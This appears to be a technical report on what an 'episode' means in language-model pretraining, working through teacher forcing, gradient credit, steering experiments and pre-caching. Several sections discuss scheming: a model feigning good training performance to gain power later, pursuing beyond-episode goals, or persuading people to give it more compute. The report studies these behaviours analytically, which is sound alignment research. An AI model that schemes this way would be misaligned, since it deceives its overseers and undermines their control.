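# What counts as an episode when a language model is pretrained to predict the next token

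## The question, the training method and two meanings of “episode”

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its training begins with pretraining, in which developers run the network on enormous collections of existing writing and adjust it to give higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Pretraining involves no instructions, conversations or rewards from people. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

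People who study the risks of advanced AI usually use the word “episode” when they ask how far ahead pretraining pushes a model to look. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a program acts, receives rewards and gradually learns to act in ways that bring more of them. A game of chess is a typical episode. Pretraining has no games or moves, so it is unclear what “episode” should refer to, and some arguments about whether AI systems could acquire hidden long-term goals depend on the answer.

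### How pretraining works

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. If each word counts as one token, the sentence “So long and thanks for all the fish” has eight. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses its opening words to illustrate training. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. An earlier draft of the book (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives common lengths of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and lengths in the millions with special long-context methods.

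The usual network is the transformer. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each token in the window, called the activations at that token, and refines the list through a stack of layers. Only one component, attention, carries information from one token to another. At each layer, attention gives token *i* a weighted sum of what the layer below computed for the tokens up to and including *i*, with larger weights on the more relevant ones. Language models use causal attention, which gives every token after *i* a weight of zero. Without that restriction, the network could copy the next word instead of predicting it. At “thanks”, the network can use only “So”, “long”, “and” and “thanks” itself. Three words later, at “the”, it can also use whatever it computed at “thanks”.

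At every position the model outputs a prediction, that is, its probabilities for the next token. In the textbook's illustration the probabilities after “So long and thanks for” are 0.44 for “all”, 0.33 for “the”, 0.15 for “your” and 0.08 for “that”. Log loss, which Jurafsky and Martin call cross-entropy loss, scores a prediction by the probability it gave to the token that the text really contains:

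loss at position *t* = −log *p*(token *t*+1 | tokens 1 to *t*)

The text continues with “all”, so the loss (with natural logarithms) is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the model had given “all” a probability of only 0.08, the loss would have been 2.53, and with a probability of 1 it would have been zero. When the next token is uncertain, the average loss is lowest if the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so overconfidence and excessive caution both raise it.

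Training averages these losses over all the positions and then changes the weights, the adjustable numbers that define the network. The gradient gives the rate at which the average loss would change as each weight increases. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the losses through each operation that contributed to them. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The network uses the same weights at every position, so one update changes how it handles both “So” and “the”.

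Suppose that after “for” the model had put its highest probability on “the”. The next input would still be “all”, because training uses the model's predictions only to compute the loss and always gives it the true earlier tokens as input. This method is called teacher forcing. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits it to Williams and Zipser (1989) and describes it as the way developers in practice train models that produce text from left to right.

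When a model generates text, the software picks a token from the model's probabilities and appends it to the input, so each choice affects everything after it. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) defines teacher-forced training and left-to-right generation as two distinct kinds of next-token prediction. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a discrepancy between them, since training uses true tokens as input where generation uses the model's own. Confusing the two can easily lead to mistakes about episodes, because a word that a chatbot chooses can change the rest of a conversation, while a prediction about a finished text doesn't change that text.

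Teacher forcing also lets the network compute all seven predictions for the sentence, from “long” to “fish”, in one parallel pass. Backpropagation then runs once over all seven losses, and the weights change once, so the model cannot learn from its mistake on “long” before it predicts “and”. The only order within the pass is from one layer to the next, with the activations at “thanks” in one layer available at “the” in the next. The loss on “fish” comes “later” than the prediction of “for” only in the sense that “fish” is further along the text. Both losses are computed together, and the author had finished the sentence long before training began.

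### Carlsmith's two concepts

According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an episode in current reinforcement learning of language models ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token. The response is then complete and can be rewarded. The episode's length therefore depends on the model's behavior. Pretraining has no equivalent, because a document ends where its author stopped, whatever the model predicts.

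*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report Joe Carlsmith wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, offers a more careful vocabulary that separates two meanings of "episode". An intuitive episode is whatever natural-seeming unit people decide to call an episode, such as a game for a chess program or an interaction with a user for a chatbot. It has no mechanistic definition. The incentivized episode depends on how the training process operates. For a model that acts at time *t*1, it is “the temporal unit after t1 that training actively punishes the model for not optimizing”. Punishment here means the update to the weights. If an act has bad consequences within that span, the gradients push the weights away from producing it. Consequences after the span do not affect the gradients.

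The incentivized episode cannot be longer than the training run. If a run starts on January 1 and ends on July 1, the episode is at most six months long, because no update depended on anything further in the future. It may be far shorter.

Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to get as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. Coins gained after that have no effect on the reward, so the incentivized episode is ten minutes long. The model could still learn the goal of maximizing gold coins over all time. Both goals may earn the same reward within the ten minutes, and training could favor the longer-term goal for another reason, for instance if it is simpler to represent. Carlsmith doesn't much mind if people say that training then "selects for" the longer-term goal, but he still classes that goal as extending beyond the episode because the later coins themselves never affected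 a gradient.

This rests on a condition Carlsmith calls causal sensitivity. The consequence has to occur first, and the gradient has to respond to it afterwards. He considers a supervisor who is very good at predicting how many coins a move will eventually bring and who rewards the model based on that prediction, before any coins appear. Training would then respond to the future in a sense, but he excludes such cases from the definition. He also admits that he has no precise technical version of the condition, and a commenter on his online posting of the section called the whole concept confused. The condition is fairly easy to apply to pretraining, though, because the only consequences at issue are losses. A later loss falls within the incentivized episode of an act if the act helped to cause the loss and the weight update then responds to the loss by way of that act.

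Carlsmith defines the episode in calendar time, but notes that a model's own sense of time, if it has one, might be measured in tokens or in passes through the network. Tokens are the better measure for pretraining. A whole window goes through the network in one pass, so an episode measured in calendar time would last roughly one training step whether the window held a hundred tokens or a million.

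People tend to choose intuitive episodes that training seems unable to reach past, for instance because the environment resets at the end. They are often right, but calling something an episode does not make it the incentivized one. One of Carlsmith's examples of this mistake is treating the prediction of a single token as the episode and inferring that training never directly pressures a language model to think further ahead. He writes that this inference would be mistaken because, as he understands it, a transformer's training also rewards computation that helps with later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trace this pressure to gradients that run from later losses back to earlier positions.

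### Why the length of the episode matters

In Carlsmith's usage, a model schemes when it deliberately tries to perform well in training as a way to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer has to understand that it is a model in training and know what the training rewards. (Carlsmith counts any feedback signal used to compute the gradients as “reward”, so in pretraining reward means low loss.) The schemer also needs a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about what happens after the incentivized episode, and it has to conclude that doing well in training now will bring the power to pursue that goal.

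Carlsmith put the probability of substantial scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat-better-than-human model that developers pretrained and then trained with human feedback on long real-world tasks. He says the number is a gut estimate, and it does not apply to pretraining alone.

The incentivized episode matters here partly by definition, since we can't say which goals lie beyond the episode without knowing where it ends. It also matters because training penalizes behavior that reduces reward within it. Suppose a model has five minutes to solve a math problem and spends them writing an impassioned letter urging the world to solve it sometime in the next century. Training will penalize that because the letter reduces the model's reward within the five minutes. If a beyond-episode goal doesn't reduce reward within the episode, the gradients won't weaken it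 in this way.

Analysts who take the episode to be shorter than it is may therefore read ordinary preparation for later text, which training directly encourages, as evidence of a goal that goes beyond what training encourages. If they take the episode to be longer than it is, they will conclude that training pushed the model to care about long-range outcomes when it did not.

### Three candidates and a procedure

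The three obvious candidates for an episode in pretraining are a single token, a document and a context window. A token could be an episode because each prediction has its own loss, which depends only on how well the prediction fits the next token. A document is the closest thing in pretraining to a game of chess, since it has a beginning and an end, and what happens early on affects what happens later. A context window is what the network processes in one pass, and attention ordinarily doesn't reach beyond it.

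A document and a window can be very different lengths. If the window holds 8,000 tokens, a novel of 90,000 tokens needs twelve windows. A news item of 300 tokens takes up a small part of one, and developers often fill the rest with unrelated documents, a practice called packing.

Picking the candidate that feels most natural would only give another intuitive episode. Carlsmith advises looking in detail at how the gradients flow, which requires distinguishing two relations, influence and credit. An act influences a later loss if changing the act would change the loss. An act receives credit from a later loss if the gradient of that loss traces back to the act, so that the update makes the act better at lowering that loss.

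An action can influence later reward without training giving it credit for that reward. Carlsmith gives an example in which an agent can either take 1 point of reward for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The experimenters have chosen to call each day an episode, though today's choice affects tomorrow's reward. Suppose the learning method updates the agent on each day's action using only that day's reward. If yesterday's agent was generous, today's agent gets 10 points for giving and 11 for taking. If yesterday's agent was selfish, it gets 0 for giving and 1 for taking. Taking earns one point more in both cases, so the updates favor taking, and they never reinforce yesterday's generosity for raising today's reward. Carlsmith reports that simple agents trained with one standard method do learn to take in an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020), though he calls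 his understanding of the reason hazy and suspects that details of the method could change the result. Pretraining leaves less room for such doubts, because backpropagation follows a definite path through the network's computation that we can trace.

That suggests a procedure, which works for any version of next-token training:

1. Choose the act. At each token the model outputs a prediction, and it also computes activations that later positions can read through attention. These are different acts, and their episodes may differ in length.
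2. List the later losses that the act influences. If changing the act would leave a loss exactly as it was, that loss drops out.
3. Ask which of the remaining losses send credit back to the act. This depends on the training code as well as on the network, since developers can block a gradient while leaving the influence in place.
4. Find where the credit stops. The last token whose loss still sends credit back marks the end of the incentivized episode for that act, whether or not it coincides with the end of a token, a document or a window.
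5. Only then reason about goals. The earlier steps establish which consequences training responds to, and a model may still come to care about others, as the collector of gold coins might.

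## Tracing what a prediction can affect once it is made

In the textbook sentence, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". If we changed only that output, to 0.90 or to 0.01, and kept every activation the same, the loss at that position would fall to 0.11 or rise to 4.61. The losses on "the" and "fish" would not change, because teacher forcing puts the text's actual word, "all", into the next position whatever the model predicted. The prediction affects only its own loss and can't receive credit from any other, so its incentivized episode is one token long.

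Holding the activations fixed matters because most changes to a real network that alter a prediction also alter activations that later positions use, and gradients from later losses flow back to those activations. But the prediction itself is just the final list of probabilities, and training uses that list only to compute the loss.

A prediction can affect other losses by one indirect route. The loss on "all" contributes to an update of the weights, and the updated weights produce every prediction in the rest of the training run. A bad guess in March therefore has a tiny effect on the losses in June. But backpropagation starts afresh with each batch of text, so no gradient runs from a June loss back to the March prediction. The March prediction gets no credit for its effect on June's losses, just as the agent's generosity got no credit for raising the next day's reward.

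### Why the true probabilities give the lowest loss

A prediction can lower only its own loss, so the best prediction is the true probabilities, which give the lowest average log loss. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is a method of grading forecasts, and *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines one as proper if reporting the true probabilities earns the best average score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

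That can seem odd, as the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out, because log loss looks only at the outcome that occurred. The explanation is that probabilities have to add up to one, so raising one means lowering another. Suppose tokens A and B have true probabilities *p*A and *p*B, and the model reports *q*A and *q*B. Moving a sliver ε of probability from B to A lowers the loss by about ε/*q*A in the texts where A comes next and raises it by about ε/*q*B in the texts where B does. On average the loss changes by

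ε × (*p*B/*q*B − *p*A/*q*A)

If the ratio of true to reported probability differs between two tokens, shifting some probability from one to the other lowers the expected loss. The model can't lower it any further only when the ratio is the same for every token. Since both sets of probabilities add up to one, that ratio must be one.

The survey uses a case where three outcomes have true probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Reporting those probabilities gives an average loss of 0.500, while reporting 0.9 and 0.1 for the first two gives 0.545. Reporting certainty in the first outcome gives an infinite loss one time in five.

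The next token in any one document is already fixed, so a token's "true probability" means how often it would follow the same preceding words across the population of texts from which the training data come. Most long passages occur only once, so the model has to estimate those frequencies from similar passages.

Accepting a slightly worse loss on one token in exchange for a better one later cannot improve on predicting the true distribution at every token. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that with a strictly proper rule at each token, the total loss reaches its minimum only when every token's predicted distribution matches the true one. For log loss, this also follows from the product rule. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the sum of the token losses is −ln of the passage's probability. The best forecast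 of whole passages is their true distribution, which fixes the true probability of each next token, so grading one token at a time and grading the entire passage lead to the same predictions.

### An illustration with “a” and “an”

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in 60% of texts the words “For lunch she packed” continue with “a” and then “pear”, “peach” or “banana”, each equally often. In the other 40% they continue with “an” and then always “apple”. Let *q* be the probability the model gives to “a”, and suppose it has already learned the frequencies of the fruits perfectly. Its average loss on the article is

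−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

The later loss, on the fruit, is ln 3 after “a” and zero after “an”. Since “a” appears in 60% of the texts, the later loss averages 0.6 ln 3, or about 0.659, whatever the value of *q*. Even if the model put all its probability on “an”, it would still have to predict a pear, a peach or a banana in 60% of the texts, because its predictions don't change the texts. Only the article's loss depends on *q*, and it is lowest at *q* = 0.60.

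Now change the procedure. The software draws an article at random from the model's own prediction, feeds that article back in, and takes the fruit from whichever branch the draw selected. It still scores the prediction of the article against the original text. The fruit costs ln 3 whenever the model's own draw is “a”, which happens with probability *q*, so the later loss now averages *q* ln 3. Suppose too that training gives the article prediction credit for this. The quantity to minimize becomes

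−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*) + *q* ln 3

Setting its slope to zero gives −0.6/*q* + 0.4/(1 − *q*) + ln 3 = 0, and the solution is *q* ≈ 0.35. A model trained this way would understate the probability of “a” because “an” leads to an easier word. That is steering. (Without the credit, the extra term would contribute nothing to the update and the optimum would go back to 0.60, even though the model's draws still decided the fruit.)

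| Average loss, in nats | *q* = 0.60 | *q* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| On the article | 0.673 | 0.802 |
| On the fruit, under teacher forcing | 0.659 | 0.659 |
| Total under teacher forcing | 1.332 | 1.461 |
| On the fruit, if the model's draw decides it | 0.659 | 0.385 |
| Total if the model's draw decides it | 1.332 | 1.187 |

Loss is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Under teacher forcing, reporting 0.35 raises the loss by about 0.129 nats each time the phrase appears, without lowering it anywhere else, so the gradient pushes *q* back up. When the model's draw decides the fruit and training gives credit for it, the same report lowers the loss by about 0.145 nats overall.

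The penalty for a small departure is very small. Reporting 0.59 instead of 0.60 adds about 0.0002 nats to the loss, so a slight error in that direction could persist for a long time in training, but nothing in the loss would make it grow. With the extra term, the same step reduces the loss on the fruit by about 0.011 nats, some fifty times the increase on the article. Even weak credit for the consequences of a prediction would therefore shift the optimum a little.

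### Looking ahead without steering

A model can reach 0.60 in more than one way. It might have learned how often "a" follows "packed". Or it might work out which fruits are likely, give 0.2 each to the pear, the peach and the banana and 0.4 to the apple, and add up the probabilities of those that need "a". The second method is look-ahead because the model works out a later word, though it does so only to predict the article. Steering would use the same knowledge about fruit to report something other than 0.60.

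*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports look-ahead of this kind inside Qwen-3, a family of openly available language models. The researchers gave the models descriptions such as “Someone who handles financial records is” and recorded whether the next token was “a” or “an”. The right article depends on a noun that hasn't appeared yet, here “accountant”. The test set had 458 professions and objects, of which 105 needed “an”. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always answered “a”. The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the “an” cases right.

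To see how it did so, Hanna and Ameisen broke the activations down into features, components that each tend to respond to one concept. At the word "is", before any article, features for "accountant" were already active. Switching such features off lowered the probability of "an" in cases the model had got right, and multiplying them by five raised it sharply in cases the model had got wrong. Neither change had much effect where the answer was "a", which is the usual article.

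Most of this work used models that were trained further after pretraining. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base models, which had only been pretrained. Base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters got more of the "an" cases right than their further-trained counterparts. On a similar task with "is" and "are", the base models did much worse. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data, since the "a"/"an" task resembles ordinary text and the "is"/"are" task involves arithmetic.

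They call this behavior backward planning because the model works back from a goal word to a context that suits it. That is a fair description when the model is writing. In pretraining, though, the word “accountant” is already in the text, and raising the probability of “an” is an inference about what the author wrote next. The experiment wasn't designed to detect steering and couldn't have detected it. It recorded which article got the higher probability when the noun was nearly certain, and a shift like the one from 0.60 to 0.35 could only be detected by comparing the model's probabilities with a known true frequency.

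Teacher forcing may even weaken the pressure to look ahead. A model that wrongly writes “a” when generating text has to continue from it, and “a accountant” is ungrammatical. If the model makes the same mistake in pretraining, its next input is still the “an” from the training text. The mistake raises the loss on “an” but doesn't make “accountant” any harder to predict. Hanna and Ameisen, drawing on *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, suggest this weaker pressure as one reason why planning appears only in larger models, after they have exhausted simpler ways of lowering the loss.

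### The claim that pretraining is consequence-blind

Researchers on AI-safety forums call a system consequence-blind if it chooses its outputs without regard to what those outputs will bring about, even if it can think about the future. The argument that pretraining favors such systems generalizes the argument about *q*. The text exists before the model predicts it, so no prediction can make a text easier to predict, and training never rewards one for doing so.

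The argument depends on the assumption that the model does not affect the data. A forum critic of the argument compared language models with recommender systems, whose objective, predicting the user's next click, is also short-sighted. A recommender can still do better over time by nudging its users toward more predictable tastes, and the critic cited simulations in which this happens. His real-world evidence was thin, and a study of YouTube found no such effect. He thought a very capable language model might likewise lower its loss by persuading people to give it more computing power and data.

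Recommender systems differ from pretraining on a fixed text in how predictions affect the data. A recommendation changes what the user clicks on later, and those clicks go into training, whereas predicting the next word of a finished novel does not change the novel. The recommender example is still useful because it shows how little has to change for the argument to fail. If a developer collects new training text that an earlier version of the model wrote or influenced, the data do depend on a model, and we have to ask again whether training credits predictions for their effects on later data.

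The persuasion scenario has a different flaw. Under teacher forcing, the loss scores each output against the next token of the document, regardless of what the output leads to. This holds even though a model that talked people into giving it more computing power might well end up with a lower loss.

The forum post *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS* accepts that pretraining seems likely to produce consequence-blind models and asks how to check. It proposes giving language models a version of the game in which agents can take a point for themselves or help the next day's agent, from an earlier experiment that the post's author worked on. The post lists several ways a model might fail to be consequence-blind. It might have learned to pursue an objective of its own, it might reason about its choices in an unusual way that treats fixed data as if they depended on those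 choices, or it might just be imitating people, whose writing shows that they care about consequences all the time.

That last possibility makes the test hard to interpret. The model needs a goal for the game, and there is no obvious way to give a pretrained model one. If the experimenter describes the goal in a prompt, the model may play as a far-sighted person in such a text would. The post recommends instead training the model briefly on the game with rewards that count only the current move. It describes a model that still sacrificed points for later ones as a serious warning sign. A commenter called the difficulty of separating the model's own behavior from its imitation of characters a central obstacle to such tests. One suggested remedy was to use material, perhaps an invented language, so unlike the training data that imitation couldn't explain the result. The post proposes the test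 but reports no results.

The post also mentions that a system can fail the original test when ordinary supervised learning sits inside an outer loop that selects among learning procedures. Pretraining has something like an outer loop, since developers compare runs and keep the settings that work best. If they compare runs by loss on held-out text, the outer loop makes no difference, because a prediction can't alter held-out text either. Selecting models by how users respond to their output would be different, because the output can affect those responses.

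### The steering experiments on GPT-3-era models

In 2022 two researchers posted what they believed was the first public experiment on this question. They expected to find steering in InstructGPT, OpenAI's versions of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions, because that training was based on judgments of whole answers. They compared it with plain GPT-3, a base model.

Each prompt contained two statements labeled A and B and a request for one or the other with equal probability, and it ended with “Answer:”. In the test prompts, one statement was harmless and the other was false or abusive. The researchers built more than 1,000 prompts from about 25 templates and 32 pairs of statements, varied the order, and compared the probabilities of “A” and “B” as the next token. Because the letters themselves are neutral, the researchers thought that a model that avoided the letter in front of an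 abusive sentence might be anticipating that it would have to write the sentence.

Three of the four InstructGPT models noticeably favored the harmless option. Plain GPT-3 split almost evenly on average, and so did the InstructGPT models on control prompts where both statements were harmless or both were offensive. The researchers cautioned that the error bars should be read as somewhat too narrow because the prompts reused the same few dozen statements.

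They then withdrew the natural interpretation of their result. A model might give "A" a low probability just because the letter stands next to abusive words in the prompt, without anticipating anything. It also turned out that OpenAI had trained most of these InstructGPT models to imitate human demonstrations and the model outputs that human raters scored highest. Many people had wrongly assumed that these models were trained with reinforcement learning.

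The researchers designed a follow-up to separate the two explanations. Some prompts would ask only for a letter, while others would describe a coin flip and tell the model to say the whole statement, so that choosing "A" would commit it to the abuse. A much stronger bias in the second kind would suggest steering. The experiment was still running when they posted.

Commenters criticized the experiment's design. One imagined a prompt introducing a conversation in which an AI never says anything offensive. Any good predictor would then avoid a letter that leads to an insult, since insults are rare in conversations with that description. He expected a competent model to show the same bias in every version of the experiment and concluded that the label "short-sighted" should apply to all of them or to none. The researchers agreed about his prompt but thought that a bias would be harder to explain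 away if it appeared without such an introduction and grew when the model had to repeat the statement.

Another commenter objected to their definition, under which a far-sighted model accepts a worse loss on the next token to get a better total. He argued that with a proper loss, a model cannot improve its total this way, for the same reason that the sum of the losses in the fruit example is lowest at 0.60.

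A third pointed to “a” and “an” as evidence that GPT-3 did think beyond the next token. Given a description of a fierce orange predator from India, GPT-3 gave “a” the higher probability, as in “a tiger”. For a clever orange ape from Indonesia, it divided its probability about 55 to 45 between the two articles and went on to write “orangutan” after either. He noted that plenty of people write “a orangutan”. The researchers replied that inferring “orangutan” helps to predict “an”, which this report calls look-ahead. By far-sighted behavior they meant what it calls steering, where a model gives up accuracy on “an” to make “orangutan” easier to predict.

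The critics have the better case about pretraining. To detect steering, we need to know what the probabilities would be without it. We can't infer them from an instruction to choose with equal probability, because real documents with such instructions may not split evenly, and InstructGPT's training was designed to change which answers were likely. The even split in plain GPT-3 is consistent with no steering, but it would also be consistent with a small model whose output depended little on the two statements.

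The researchers sketched a better test for base models. Suppose a training set contains the word “this” 9,999 times in ordinary sentences and once before a strange symbol and a long run of the letter *a*. The run is extremely easy to predict, so a model that steers text toward easy predictions would benefit from making the symbol likely after “this”. A model that doesn't steer would give the symbol a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The researchers reported no results and warned that finding such cases in a real training set could be laborious.

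### What newer models show

No experiment published since then appears to measure steering directly in a base model, but there is some indirect evidence. Steering toward easy words should make a model's own text more predictable to it than human text, as the fruit example shows. A model's average loss on text it wrote itself is called its entropy. In the example, the unsteered model has an entropy of 1.33 nats, the same as its loss on human text. The steering model that reports 0.35 has an entropy of only 1.03 nats, but its loss on human text is 1.46.

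Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared entropy with loss on human text in base models from four families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a programming solution and let it write up to 1,024 more. Contrary to what steering would produce, the models' entropy was higher than their loss on the human continuations, and the gap widened as the text went on.

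It isn't conclusive, because another process pushes in that direction. A model that happens to write something rare and strange has to continue from it, becomes less certain, and writes more strange things. This accumulation of errors could easily hide a modest amount of steering.

Further training to follow instructions had the opposite effect in the same study. It lowered entropy and raised the loss on human text, and the largest models ended up with too little entropy. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that an instruction-trained model became markedly more certain when reading text it had generated itself, while the base model, reading the same texts, barely distinguished that text from other models' writing. Both results fit the common view, expressed in If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, that reinforcement learning adds steering to what used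 to be pure prediction, but they don't establish it. Cao and colleagues got the same combination of lower entropy and higher loss just by making likely tokens more likely at every step, a method that takes no account of what comes later.

The paper also describes a procedure that sounds like steering, since it adjusts the probability of each candidate token according to how uncertain the text after it would be. Under some assumptions, the procedure provably corrects the model's entropy without raising the loss on human text, because it sets the size of each adjustment by minimizing that loss. If a model gave “a” a probability of 0.70, lowering that probability because “a” leads to a harder word would reduce the loss until the probability reached 0.60. Lowering it further would raise the loss, so the procedure would stop there. A model that learned to lower the probability of tokens with uncertain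 continuations might therefore only be correcting its own errors.

The same reasoning applies to whether steering could persist unnoticed through a long training run. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) assumes that base models are close to "locally loss-optimal", which means roughly that no adjustment simple enough for the model to learn would lower their loss. Correcting a consistent tilt toward easy continuations would lower the loss, so if the assumption holds, a base model shouldn't have a tilt that it could easily learn to correct.

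Training a small model from scratch on text with known frequencies, such as the fruit sentences, would be a more direct test. If its probability for “a” settled well below 0.60, something other than the log loss on the article would have to be lowering it.

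## Tracing which later losses shape the computation at a token

The activations at a token can affect the losses on later predictions as well as the loss on the next token, because later positions read them through attention. If we overwrote the activations at "thanks" in the textbook sentence, the loss on the next word, "for", would probably change, and the losses on "all", "the" and "fish" might change too. Whether training also shapes the computation at "thanks" to reduce those losses depends on whether their gradients reach it.

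### How credit travels back through attention

The network predicts "fish" at the position of "the". Suppose that one attention layer there puts a weight of 0.3 on what the layer below computed at "thanks". If a number at "thanks" rises by a small amount, the matching number at "the" rises by 0.3 times as much. Backpropagation uses the same 0.3 on the way back. If the loss on "fish" falls at a rate of 2 as the number at "the" rises, it falls at a rate of 0.6 as the number at "thanks" rises, and that 0.6 is the credit that the computation at "thanks" receives by this route. (Real attention also transforms the numbers before adding them up, and the weight itself depends on the activations at "thanks". Both add further terms of the same kind.)

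Gradient can also reach an earlier token indirectly, through the tokens in between. The activations at "thanks" feed into those at "for" and "all", which in turn feed into those at "the". Wu and colleagues write the gradient between two positions as a sum over all the chains connecting them. There are four chains from "the" back to "thanks": the direct one, one through "for", one through "all" and one through both. The number of chains doubles with each extra token in between, but a chain of three steps needs three layers of attention, so the number of layers limits how long a chain can be.

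### The off-diagonal terms

To separate the effects of the different losses, Wu and colleagues first imagine that every position has its own copy of the weights. The loss at position *j* then depends only on copies 1 to *j*, because causal attention hides everything later. In a real network all the copies are the same, and the gradient of the total loss becomes a double sum:

∇ℓ = Σ*i* Σ*j*≥*i* ∇*i* ℓ*j*

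Here ℓ*j* is the loss at position *j*, and ∇*i* ℓ*j* is the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights used at position *i*. For the last four predictions in the textbook sentence, the terms form a triangle:

| Weights used at | Loss on "for" | Loss on "all" | Loss on "the" | Loss on "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thanks" | own | later | later | later |
| "for" | – | own | later | later |
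| "all" | – | – | own | later |
| "the" | – | – | – | own |

The diagonal terms push the computation at each position toward lowering that position's own loss, and the off-diagonal terms push it toward lowering later losses. The full sentence has seven diagonal terms and 21 off-diagonal ones, while a window with 8,000 predictions has 8,000 diagonal terms and about 32 million off-diagonal ones. These counts don't show how strong the terms are, since many may be close to zero. But training adds all the terms into a single update, so the same step makes the computation at "thanks" better at predicting "for" and at supplying whatever helps predict "fish".

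Wu and colleagues expect the off-diagonal terms to produce pre-caching, in which the network computes something at one token because it will help at later tokens, even if it is irrelevant to predicting the next one. They contrast this with the "breadcrumbs" explanation, in which the features that best serve the present prediction happen to be the ones that later predictions need, so the network helps those predictions without any pressure to do so.

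Breadcrumbs can work without the off-diagonal terms because Wu and colleagues count the attention weights that read an earlier activation as part of the later position's computation. The diagonal terms can therefore train the model to use earlier activations well. The off-diagonal terms are needed only to train the computation at an earlier position specifically to help later ones.

It can be hard to tell whether a computation helps predict the next word or only later ones. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous janus, uses the words "The Eiffel Tower" as an example. Research on how models recall facts suggests that the network starts retrieving facts about the tower, such as its location, as soon as the name appears. The post says the next word is almost certainly "is", which these facts don't help predict, and so treats the retrieval as preparation for later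 words. That may be right, but some texts continue with "in Paris", and in those the location helps predict the very next words.

### A circuit that depends on preparation

The induction head is a cleaner case. It is a circuit that allows a network to repeat phrases from earlier in the text. Suppose an article mentions "Dr Okafor" and then, 400 tokens later, has "Dr" again. Treating each word as one token, the circuit works in two steps:

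1. In one layer, attention at every token looks back one place and stores which token was there. At "Okafor", the network stores a note that the previous token was "Dr".
2. In a higher layer, attention at the second "Dr" searches the earlier positions for a note that matches "Dr". It finds the one at "Okafor", and the network raises the probability of "Okafor" as the next word.

The note does little to help predict the word after the first "Okafor", which might be "said" or "was". It helps 400 tokens later, when the network has to predict "Okafor" again. If the note raises the probability of "Okafor" from 0.01 to 0.80 (both numbers are invented), the loss falls from 4.61 to 0.22. The gradient of that loss runs back through the attention in the second step to the stored note, and then to the weights that produced it. This is an off-diagonal term with *i* and *j* about 400 positions apart.

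Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, argue that training cannot directly favor such a circuit without the off-diagonal gradients. If knowing the previous token never helped to predict the next one, at any position, the diagonal gradients would not push the network to store it, and the second step would have nothing to find. When they blocked the off-diagonal gradients, their small networks failed to learn a task of this kind. In ordinary text the previous token often helps a little in predicting the next one, so the network may first store it for that purpose and then represent it more prominently because later positions use it.

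The network uses the same weights at every position and has no access to later tokens, so it can't store the note only where a phrase will return. It has to store such notes generally. The off-diagonal terms favor doing so if the notes reduce the loss at repeated phrases more than they raise it elsewhere. The pseudonymous commenter porby, replying to Beth Barnes's post *Simulator framing and confusions about LLMs*, called this a heavy constraint, since a change to the weights has to help with many predictions before its benefits add up.

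### When preparation costs accuracy

So far, keeping the note has barely affected the present prediction. Preparing for later tokens makes the present prediction worse when the two need the same limited capacity, as in the following illustration.

A network reads two unrelated quantities, *u* and *v*, each with an average of zero and a variance of 1. It has to predict *u* now and 2*v* later, but must make both predictions from a single stored number. The loss is the squared error. The network can only scale and add, so it can't, for example, encode *v* in the distant decimal places of *u*.

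If it stores *u*, the present prediction is perfect, but the later one has no information about *v*. The best later prediction is then zero, and its average squared error is the variance of 2*v*, which is 4. If it stores *v*, the later prediction is perfect, but the best present prediction is zero, with an average squared error of 1. If it stores a mixture in which a share *m* of the stored number's variance comes from *v*, the present error is *m* and the later error is 4(1 − *m*).

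| What the network stores | Error now | Error later | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| An equal mixture (*m* = 0.5) | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| *v* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both, given room for two numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the sum stores *v* and gives up the present prediction. The diagonal gradient term pushes *m* down, because each unit of *m* adds 1 to the present error, but the off-diagonal term pushes *m* up four times as strongly. Every mixture therefore moves toward *v*.

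Whether the network stores *v* depends on how often *v* is needed later. If the network had to predict 2*v* in only one text out of five, storing *v* would reduce the loss by 0.8 on average but add 1, so the network would learn to store *u* instead. If several later positions needed *v*, as when a name recurs in a text, storing it would reduce the loss more.

Wu and colleagues define the myopia bonus as the improvement in a position's own loss when the computation there ignores the future, and the myopia malus as the resulting increase in loss at later positions. In the example, the bonus is 1 (without the minus sign they attach to it) and the malus is 4. Ignoring the future would therefore raise the total loss by 3.

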